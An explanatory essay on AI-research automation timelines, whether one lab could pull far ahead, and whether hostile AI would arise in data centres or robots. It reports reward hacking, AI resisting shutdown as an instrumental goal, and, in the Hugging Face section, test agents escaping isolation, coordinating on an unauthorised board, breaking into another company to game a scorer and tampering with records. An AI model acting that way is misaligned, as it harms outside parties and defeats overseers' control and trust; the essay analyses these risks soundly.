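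The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it plausible in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

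Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Erdil can put a one-in-five chance on upheaval within about two years and still have a later median because he thinks either the software feedback loop works and everything happens soon, or it doesn't and automation takes much longer. The median alone would not show the chance of early upheaval. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% was not huge, and that either number calls for a plan that nobody yet has.

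### What 25 researchers thought

Most public forecasts come from people who chose to make one. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead approached 182 researchers. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 by searching the literature on self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

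The interviews covered how automation would happen, what might stop it and its risks. Seventeen people described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

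People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance. Fifteen of the 25 similarly distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce any number of ideas.

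Participants offered several explanations for the split between company researchers and academics. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. But companies also attract believers, and they have investors to impress. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said that people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These incentives are a reason to discount the confidence of both groups, but they don't show which group is right. Company researchers do have access to models that outsiders haven't seen, an advantage that has grown since the interviews.

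The sample is too small and too selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field also did the main coding alone, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions into categories. Still, several participants named a testable milestone on the way to automated research, a time horizon of 40 hours, and one guessed it would take about five more doublings. The best models METR tested reached a time horizon of about a working week in November 2026, roughly 14 months later. AI has passed the milestone on METR's tasks, but people still make the large decisions in AI research.

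### One trend, two dates

Forecasters who expect automation soon often extend the growth of the time horizon. To see how much depends on the trend they choose, take METR's working week of 40 hours in mid-November 2026 as the starting point. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, and reaching it takes about 5.6 doublings, since 2^5.6 ≈ 50. METR now puts each doubling at 3.6 months, but over the longer record it was about seven. The two rates give:

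| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of one working month | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time horizon in June 2028 | about nine months | about six and a half weeks |
| Tasks of one working year | July 2028 | early 2030 |
| Tasks of ten working years | July 2029 | early 2032 |

Both columns start from the same measurement. By the time the tasks are a year long, they are about 19 months apart.

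An error in the starting point matters less. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on ordinary work inside AI companies is a half to a third of its horizon on METR's tasks. Starting at a third of a week instead of a week adds 1.6 doublings, which would delay every date by about six months at the fast rate and 11 months at the slow one.

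Which rate to use is a matter of judgement. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep multiplying the compute they use for reinforcement learning once it takes up a large share of the total. The argument is sound, but METR's latest figure still implies about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has yet to appear. Forecast dates are sensitive to the rate chosen. The AI Futures Project's April revision, which brought its date for the automated coder forward by more than a year, assumed a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5.

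Nobody knows which row of the table matters, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, which can change the predicted date enormously. For these reasons, the three now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and work out how often the result doubles. A rise from 1.5 times to 2 times would count as one doubling, because the gain goes from 0.5 to 1. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, which are often badly wrong.

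### Soon or later

By the middle of 2028, at either rate in the table, AI could do tasks that take a person more than a month. Computer work would probably be automated first, because an AI agent can read the instructions, do the work and often check the result, all on the computer. AI research is largely computer work, so it might be automated before many ordinary office jobs.

Patel's case for an early date rests on AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. A week after Patel's essay, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had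 proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Others soon confirmed the proof by computer, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* recounts.

Toby Ord has objected that AI has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. He thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory. His example is the transformer. Many researchers had seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, before 2017, and a researcher Patel knows argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might have invented it sooner.

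This is a good argument that AI doesn't need genius to speed up AI research, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer can easily check a proof, whereas a method like the transformer shows its full advantage only in expensive experiments. Defector's article makes a related point about physics, where results have been mixed and only experiments can decide between mathematically possible theories. How well the lesson from mathematics applies to AI research therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and there is little evidence about that.

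Erdil expects a later date because he doubts that better software alone could bring roughly ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence for such a jump is too weak to justify high confidence, and the conflicting estimates of whether researchers can substitute for compute support his view. Kokotajlo accepts that current AI has serious limitations, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something, but expects them to "melt away" once automated research speeds up. That can only happen if AI can automate the research while it still has those limitations. If doing research well requires learning efficiently from little data, AI will need that ability before the speed-up can begin.

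Practical experience also suggests a later date. A reader who uses AI at work all day told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress described in the essay. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely agrees about ordinary jobs. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive at work because they can't learn on the job as people do, and he calls it naive to think that GPT-6 can already automate all office work. AI research could still be an exception if enough of it consists of well-defined problems, but Patel's argument counts against reading the time horizon as a forecast for the whole economy.

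Recent forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, for expecting a later date because Good and Vinge were both too early. In 2025 Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached about three. In 2026 he expected less acceleration than METR found. The Redwood post on easily checked tasks reports that AI's time horizon on them was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when the expected figure had been about four times. These errors are a reason to give wide ranges rather than to confidently predict a date in 2027 or confidently dismiss one.

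### Can anyone move the date?

Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown rest partly on predictions about what companies and governments will choose to do. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model's goals match what people intend). According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, no security breach prompted the decision, and the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

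Delaying Anthropic's big training run by six weeks may have only a tiny effect on the date. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is so short largely because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can still look for better algorithms and run smaller experiments, and use what they find when the big training run starts.

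A wait between finishing a model and using it for research would have more effect. Amodei proposes that the law require one of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the median delay are:

| Wait before AI research use | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
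|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period lengthens every generation, so its delays accumulate and the later event moves back further than the earlier one, whereas postponing a training run causes a single delay. Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait are generous because they assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. They also come from the same forecasting model that failed to predict the speed-up METR found, so the comparison between the policies is more trustworthy than the number of days.

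Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept to such a plan. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it released other new models on 9 November. Its 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. The author still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

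A company that slows down alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, since a company can lose customers, investors and researchers with each week it waits.

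In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants governments to help set the pace of AI development but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States couldn't do it alone.

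## Would one project pull far ahead of the rest?

If AI progress is speeding up, a company only a few months behind the leader could fall too far behind to catch up, unless the leader slows down. One company or government might then have much more capable AI than anyone else. If improvements spread quickly, many projects would have similarly capable AI. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which outcome was more likely in 2008, on a blog they shared, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in capability by a single system.

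### UberTool and the basement

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. It keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

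Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because better tools did not improve the brains of the people designing them. An AI that could rewrite its own program would improve the designer itself. He believed intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that perhaps ten deep insights separated the AI of the time from human level. A small project that found them could produce a system that outgrew the rest of the world in weeks, though he said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

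Hanson expected AI to greatly speed up growth across the whole economy, with many firms trading and copying one another's advances. He compared AI with the three events that had most increased the growth rate of human capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were more widely shared each time. Humans left other apes far behind, but latecomers to farming and industry could still do well, mainly because information leaked more easily.

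Hanson also listed conditions that affect how equal competitors are. The winner pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. Competitors stay closer together when they buy from one another, share technical standards and can see what the leader is doing. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another factor, which was how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. The two therefore disagreed mainly about which conditions would matter most for AI.

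They also disagreed about how to answer the question. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had already tested on real growth. Yudkowsky objected that those ideas all came from a world in which researchers' brains stayed the same. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. Before their 2011 debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, but many more people were undecided, and Hanson told them they should be.

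### Which expectations came true

Yudkowsky was badly wrong about how much compute AI would need. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson said in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. A year later, an image-recognition program called AlexNet set off the present boom. Its makers trained its neural network on graphics chips, which let them make the network far bigger. For years afterwards, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Better algorithms mattered too, but most of their measured gains depended on scale, so a small project with brilliant ideas could not have got far without the chips.

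Hanson was also right that improvements would spread. Yudkowsky expected each AI's improvements to stay with that AI because the designs of 2008 were incompatible. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many styles and then settle on one. Most leading models are now transformers, so a better method discovered at one company can usually help the others. Merging what two separately trained language models have learned is still hard, but a developer can train one model on another's answers.

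Yudkowsky did better on other points. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in millions of facts by hand, and thought simulations of scanned human brains were somewhat more likely to come first than AI programmed by people. Yudkowsky dismissed most of Cyc as bogus and expected programmed AI first. Language models have since far surpassed Cyc, and simulating a whole human brain still looks distant.

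They also disagreed about how much AI would need from human culture, and the evidence is mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go within days without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. But language models are far more general than a Go program, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written.

Hanson was right about compute, but that doesn't mean capability will spread widely. If AI needs enormous numbers of chips, that rules out most companies as well as basement projects, and one of the few companies that can afford the chips might still leave the others behind. A company like Anthropic, whose staff use unreleased models to build better ones, resembles UberTool more than Engelbart's team did, but unlike UberTool, it sells its tools and has rivals with similar ones.

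### Byrnes's small project

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a small group could still do it. He accepts that language models need vast amounts of compute and research, but he doesn't think they will ever reach superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different kind of AI that learns more as the brain does:

1. The human cortex is a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. This one design was able to learn farming, science and rocketry.
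2. So a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning exists, and nobody has found it yet.
3. An AI that used it could be trained to human level on about one gaming graphics card.
4. Once such an AI did anything impressive, superintelligence would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and would arrive within about two years.
5. The first system to get there could therefore overpower everyone else before they had time to react.

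This jump would not need recursive self-improvement, though that could make it faster. Byrnes bases the fourth step on the claim that language models get much of their ability easily, by imitating human text, and then struggle to go beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it reached human level. He thinks the new method is 5 to 25 years away and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it once it was known.

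In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that weaker versions would come first. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster of chips to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The companies that own such clusters would then have the advantage. Byrnes replies that an unfinished version might do nothing that language models can't already do, in which case few people would pay attention to it. That is possible, but only if the last few person-years of work supply nearly all the value, and the only evidence for this, as for the compute estimate, is Byrnes's view of how the brain works.

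The new method might also resemble present models more than Byrnes expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The more a new method has in common with present models, the more easily today's leaders could adopt it.

Byrnes explained why nobody had found the method already by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Claude, according to Defector. A simple method of learning could still have gone unnoticed, but the example now suggests that language models might find one. Byrnes expects them to be only useful research tools, like search engines. If he is wrong, the companies that can run the most copies of these models have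 the best chance of finding the method first.

### How a six-month lead grows

A large company could pull ahead without any secret method. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. In the same way, if two cars stay ten seconds apart as they speed up from 10 to 30 metres a second, the distance between them grows from 100 to 300 metres.

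Take two companies with the same number of chips, one of them six months behind the other. While software doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's is always 2^(6/4.5), or about 2.5, times as good. Now let the leader automate all its research, with the exponents from the earlier example of nine doublings (λ − β = 0.39). After t months, its software is

(1 − t/19)^(−1/0.39)

times as good as on the day it automated. The rival automates six months later and follows the same curve.

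| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software | Rival's software | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 13 | 2.6 | 4.9 times |
| 15 | 54 | 5.2 | 10.5 times |
| 18 | 1,900 | 13 | about 150 times |

The rival is six months behind in every row. The leader's advantage only about doubles in the first year, then grows thirtyfold in the next six months. At the start, the rival could match the leader's number of AI researchers with 2.5 times as many chips, which a richer company might be able to buy. By month 18, it would need about 150 times as many.

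This result depends on whether the loop keeps accelerating and how much software can improve. If the loop faded instead (λ − β = −0.39), the leader's advantage would shrink to about 1.7 times by month 18. If software could get only 30 times better, the leader would reach that limit after 14 months with an advantage of about seven times, and the rival would catch up six months later. But a lead can grow large even without self-sustaining acceleration. If automation made progress ten times faster and kept it there, and software had enough room to improve, a six-month lead would become an advantage of about 13 doublings, or 10,000 times.

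Even a large advantage in software may not be enough to dominate the world. Hanson estimated that to take over, an AI would need roughly the capacity of all humanity, about ten billion times that of one person. That is far more than a 150-fold efficiency advantage over the nearest competitor, although a company or state could do a lot of harm with less.

### What lets a rival catch up

A rival would learn a good deal from the leader, which is left out of the table. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and anyone can download them, so a newcomer doesn't have to start from nothing. The gap is larger if we count the unreleased models that leading companies use for their own research.

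A trailing developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This requires access to those answers, so a leader could largely prevent it by keeping its best model for internal research.

Knowledge also moves between companies when people change jobs. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Moves like this can strengthen a leader as easily as a rival. The same article describes two new companies trying to build self-improving AI. One, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The other, Discovery Loop, may have its own ideas but depends on Google, a much larger competitor, for computing power.

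Ideas used to spread fastest through published research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the whole industry built on it. Greenblatt says the methods behind more recent gains are largely secret, although DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published a detailed account of one of its models.

These forces are strong enough to keep several companies close together now, but they may be too slow for the later stages of an explosion. To keep the leader in the table only 2.5 times ahead at month 18, the rival would have to cut its delay from six months to about 13 days. Recruiting a researcher can take longer than that, and a big training run takes about three months. Stealing the finished model would be fast enough. Without theft, the spread of ideas would help rivals keep up mainly early on, or in an explosion that was slow throughout.

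### A society of agents

Three researchers at Google, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, reject the idea that a single mind would pull ahead. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, their 2026 paper in *Science*, argues that intelligence has always come from groups, and that each earlier "explosion" created a new way of thinking together. Language let people pass on knowledge, so no individual had to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that none of their members understood. The Sumerian system of grain accounts, for example, worked even though the scribe who kept them didn't know what they did for the economy.

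Evans and colleagues find something similar inside AI models. When developers reward a model only for getting the right answer, it starts to produce something like a conversation between different points of view, with questions and corrections. In experiments, strengthening this pattern made models more accurate on hard problems. AI agents can also make copies of themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. They therefore expect the next intelligence explosion to look like a growing city, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

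This is a good description of how the work might be organised, but it doesn't settle who would control it. A conversation inside one model runs on one company's chips, and a company that ran 20 million copies of its best model would own a whole society of agents. The copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be poorly suited to the kind of disagreement that Evans and colleagues value. Their historical examples support Hanson's point that knowledge builds up in large communities, but don't show that an AI community has to include more than one company.

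### Who could still say no

Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state that pulled ahead in AI could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. People with secret access to a company's best system could use it to win over key officials. And once AI does much of a government's work, a leader needs fewer people to cooperate in order to seize power.

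Expecting such a lead could itself be dangerous. The leader in the table is less than five times ahead after a year, but a rival government that foresaw how the lead would grow might threaten or attack while it still could. Hanson raised a similar possibility in 2008, writing that if a takeover took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard-of.

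If several groups had comparable systems, they could check one another. Evans and colleagues want governments to have their own AI to audit the AI that companies and other branches of government use. For example, a labour department's system might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. This could work as long as the auditor's AI is about as capable as the system it examines. An auditor 150 times behind would probably miss anything the company wanted to hide, so the proposal depends on governments having access to models near the frontier.

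Wide access gives more people dangerous abilities. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. In computer security, defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses about as fast as attackers can exploit them. Wide access is therefore a safer way to preserve the balance of power in computer security than in biology, but a general-purpose model provides both kinds of ability at once.

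## Would a hostile AI arise in a central system or in a robot?

A company or government that pulled ahead in AI would gain power only if its systems did what it wanted, and they might not. Most people who take this risk seriously worry more about AI that runs in data centres, the buildings that house thousands of AI chips, than about the armed robots newspapers tend to illustrate it with.

### Conflict without malice

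A hostile AI here means one that acts against human interests because its goals conflict with them. It need not hate anyone or be conscious. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technology, compares our possible position to that of ants whose nest is flooded by people building a hydroelectric dam. The builders have nothing against the ants. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it pursues a target, and it is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

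Such conflicts can begin in training. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they often reward a model for results that a computer can check. Researchers once rewarded an AI for collecting targets in a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect the same targets over and over without ever finishing the race. Training had strengthened whatever scored points, even though that wasn't quite what people wanted. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

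This does no harm in a game, but it is more serious when an AI can act in the world, because very different goals call for the same means. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task, and an AI can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. An AI with a dull goal might therefore take people's property or resist being stopped as a step towards that goal. Whether a particular AI would do this depends on how its developers trained it, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether it will from the training method.

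### The argument for data centres

The reasoning runs like this:

1. AI improves fastest where the chips, the model files and the research tools are, which is in data centres.
2. The strongest models need far more memory and power than a robot can carry.
3. Companies use their newest models internally first, where outsiders can't see them.
4. An AI on a network can spread copies of itself and act through software, money and people.
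5. A robot on its own is one machine in one place, and people can isolate it.
6. So the first AI that is both hostile and very capable will probably be in a data centre.

The first step follows because the self-improvement loop needs a lot of compute. For example, one company might run millions of AI researchers, which would take up all of its inference compute.

### What a robot can carry

The leading American companies don't publish the size of their models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI does. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies its open-weight model of July 2026, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each:

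2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes (GB)

The real files are a little larger. Hyperstack, a cloud computing company, downloaded them and measured 1,561 GB. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model has the same number of parameters.

One example of a robot's computer is the Jetson T5000, which the chip company NVIDIA designed for humanoid robots. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives its memory and power draw. NVIDIA also publishes the memory and power draw of the DGX B300, a data-centre server with eight AI chips.

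| | Robot computer (Jetson T5000) | Data-centre server (DGX B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for running AI | 128 GB | 2,300 GB |
| Power draw | 40 to 130 watts | 14,500 watts |
| Share of Kimi K3's files that fits in memory | 8% | all, with about 740 GB to spare |

The server also weighs at least 123 kg. A battery that could run the robot's computer at full power for 15 hours would run the server for about eight minutes. Cheaper robots will have even less memory, since NVIDIA's smaller mass-market module has 32 GB.

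A robot could get round the memory limit by keeping the model on a storage drive and loading only the parameters it needs, but the model would run very slowly. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce any one token, and these take up about 52 GB, which would fit in the robot's memory. But the selection changes from one token to the next, so the robot would have to keep fetching parameters from the drive, which is far slower than memory.

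A robot can run a smaller model at a usable speed. In NVIDIA's tests, the T5000 ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 12.6 tokens a second, or about 1.1 million a day. Matching OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens a day would take roughly nine million robots, all running a much weaker model.

The gap will probably narrow. If memory requirements fell 3.2-fold a year, as fast as better software has cut the cost of running open-weight models, a robot could carry a model as capable as Kimi K3 in a little over two years. Data centres would be running better models by then, but a model doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. The hardware figures are therefore good evidence about where the most capable AI will appear first, but weaker evidence about where dangerous AI could run a few years later.

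### Unseen, and on a network

Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant systems internally, so they could automate a large part of AI research without anyone outside knowing. If training has given a model a harmful tendency, that tendency can first appear on the company's own computers. The company may also be testing the model with some safeguards turned off to find out the most it can do.

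According to the Future of Life Institute, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would need no robot body, "merely an internet connection". It might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders or develop new weapons. If it needed physical work done, it could pay or trick people, who might never learn what the work was for. Unlike a robot's body, it could also move over the network. Kimi K3's files, for example, would take about three and a half hours to cross a connection of one gigabit a second.

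This argument concerns AI far beyond human ability, and it describes only what could happen. The think tank supports it by observing that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. But a clever person alone in a cage with a tiger would lose, because people control tigers with fences and guns, which many people developed over a long time. Intelligence gives control to those who have had the time and means to build something, so an AI that was only somewhat more capable than people could still fail if people noticed it early. Banks, courts and rivals limit what even brilliant people with internet connections can do.

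### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work on a separate task in an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and OpenAI had made the safeguards weaker than those on its public products.

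The agents got around these barriers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research learned from about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Between 7 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seemed to be trying to pass the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The investigators read the reasoning that agents wrote out as they went, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. The agents tampered with records to make their cheating look legitimate, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

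OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents went so far. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had obtained the right answers by cheating, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores.

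Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One noted that its target was outside its task and paused, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In a large group, a few agents willing to continue could therefore draw in others that had hesitated.

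The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

This is close to a textbook case of conflict without malice, and it fits the argument for data centres well, since the agents didn't need bodies. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%. Public products also have more protection. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, it found that these could reduce its models' tendency to break into computer systems more than 100-fold.

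Outsiders learned about this slowly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president dodged journalists' questions two days after the company disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood Research unusually detailed records, but almost all were from a single week, and the agreement excluded the company's safeguards from the inquiry.

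The incident doesn't show how agents would behave in ordinary work, because OpenAI had set them a hacking task and weakened their tendency to refuse. It also doesn't show that robots are safer. Nobody gives thousands of robots nearly impossible tasks with weakened safeguards, so we can't compare their record with that of the agents. The agents were also pursuing a test score, which is a very different goal from permanently escaping human control.

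### Robots with a shared brain

A robot is easy to isolate only if it works alone, and many robots may not. Maheshwari divides the software of a humanoid robot into layers. The layer that controls movement has to react immediately, so it needs to run on the robot, but the layer that interprets a scene and plans a complex task can take longer. A company could therefore run the planning on a large model in a data centre and send instructions to the robots over a network. A hostile AI in the data centre would then control a whole fleet, and isolating one robot would achieve very little.

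Robots that run their AI entirely on board could share a fault too. If training gives a model a harmful tendency and a company installs that model in 100,000 robots, every robot has the tendency. The same fault might extend beyond one manufacturer, since 1X, Boston Dynamics, Amazon Robotics and others build on the same NVIDIA platform.

These dangers are inferences from how people build and update such machines. No AI has taken over a fleet of robots in pursuit of its own goals. But the inference is fairly direct, and it means that even if hostile goals arose in a central system, the physical harm could happen wherever its robots were. A switch on each robot that no network command could override would be a sensible precaution, even for someone who expects hostile goals to arise in a data centre.

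### Who would replace the power supplies?

An AI without robots depends on human labour. NVIDIA's manual for the DGX B300 tells operators to replace a failed power supply immediately, and the server won't start with fewer than three of its twelve power supplies. People also run the power stations, repair the cooling equipment and make the chips. An AI that turned against people before robots could do this work would soon lose the machines it runs on.

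The Future of Life Institute would reply that the AI could hire people or deceive them. That seems plausible for small jobs, since a technician who swaps a power supply rarely asks what the server is computing. It is much harder to imagine the AI hiring or deceiving a whole industry for many years, especially once people knew that it was working against them.

An AI seeking lasting independence would probably need a large number of capable robots, and until they exist it would have a reason to cooperate with people, or at least to appear to. A society that automates its mines, power stations and chip factories gradually loses this protection. The protection also only covers the long run, since an AI could do terrible damage in a week without having to survive for years. An AI with a narrow goal, like the agents pursuing a test score, might not plan far enough ahead to take into account what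 would happen to its servers.

### Switching off a data centre

The most obvious argument against fearing a central system more than a robot is that a data centre has an address, an owner and an enormous electricity supply, so people know where it is and how to turn it off. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible and paused part of its training work. Chan and colleagues want governments, data centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause AI research in particular data centres, and to consider keeping some systems on networks with no outside connection.

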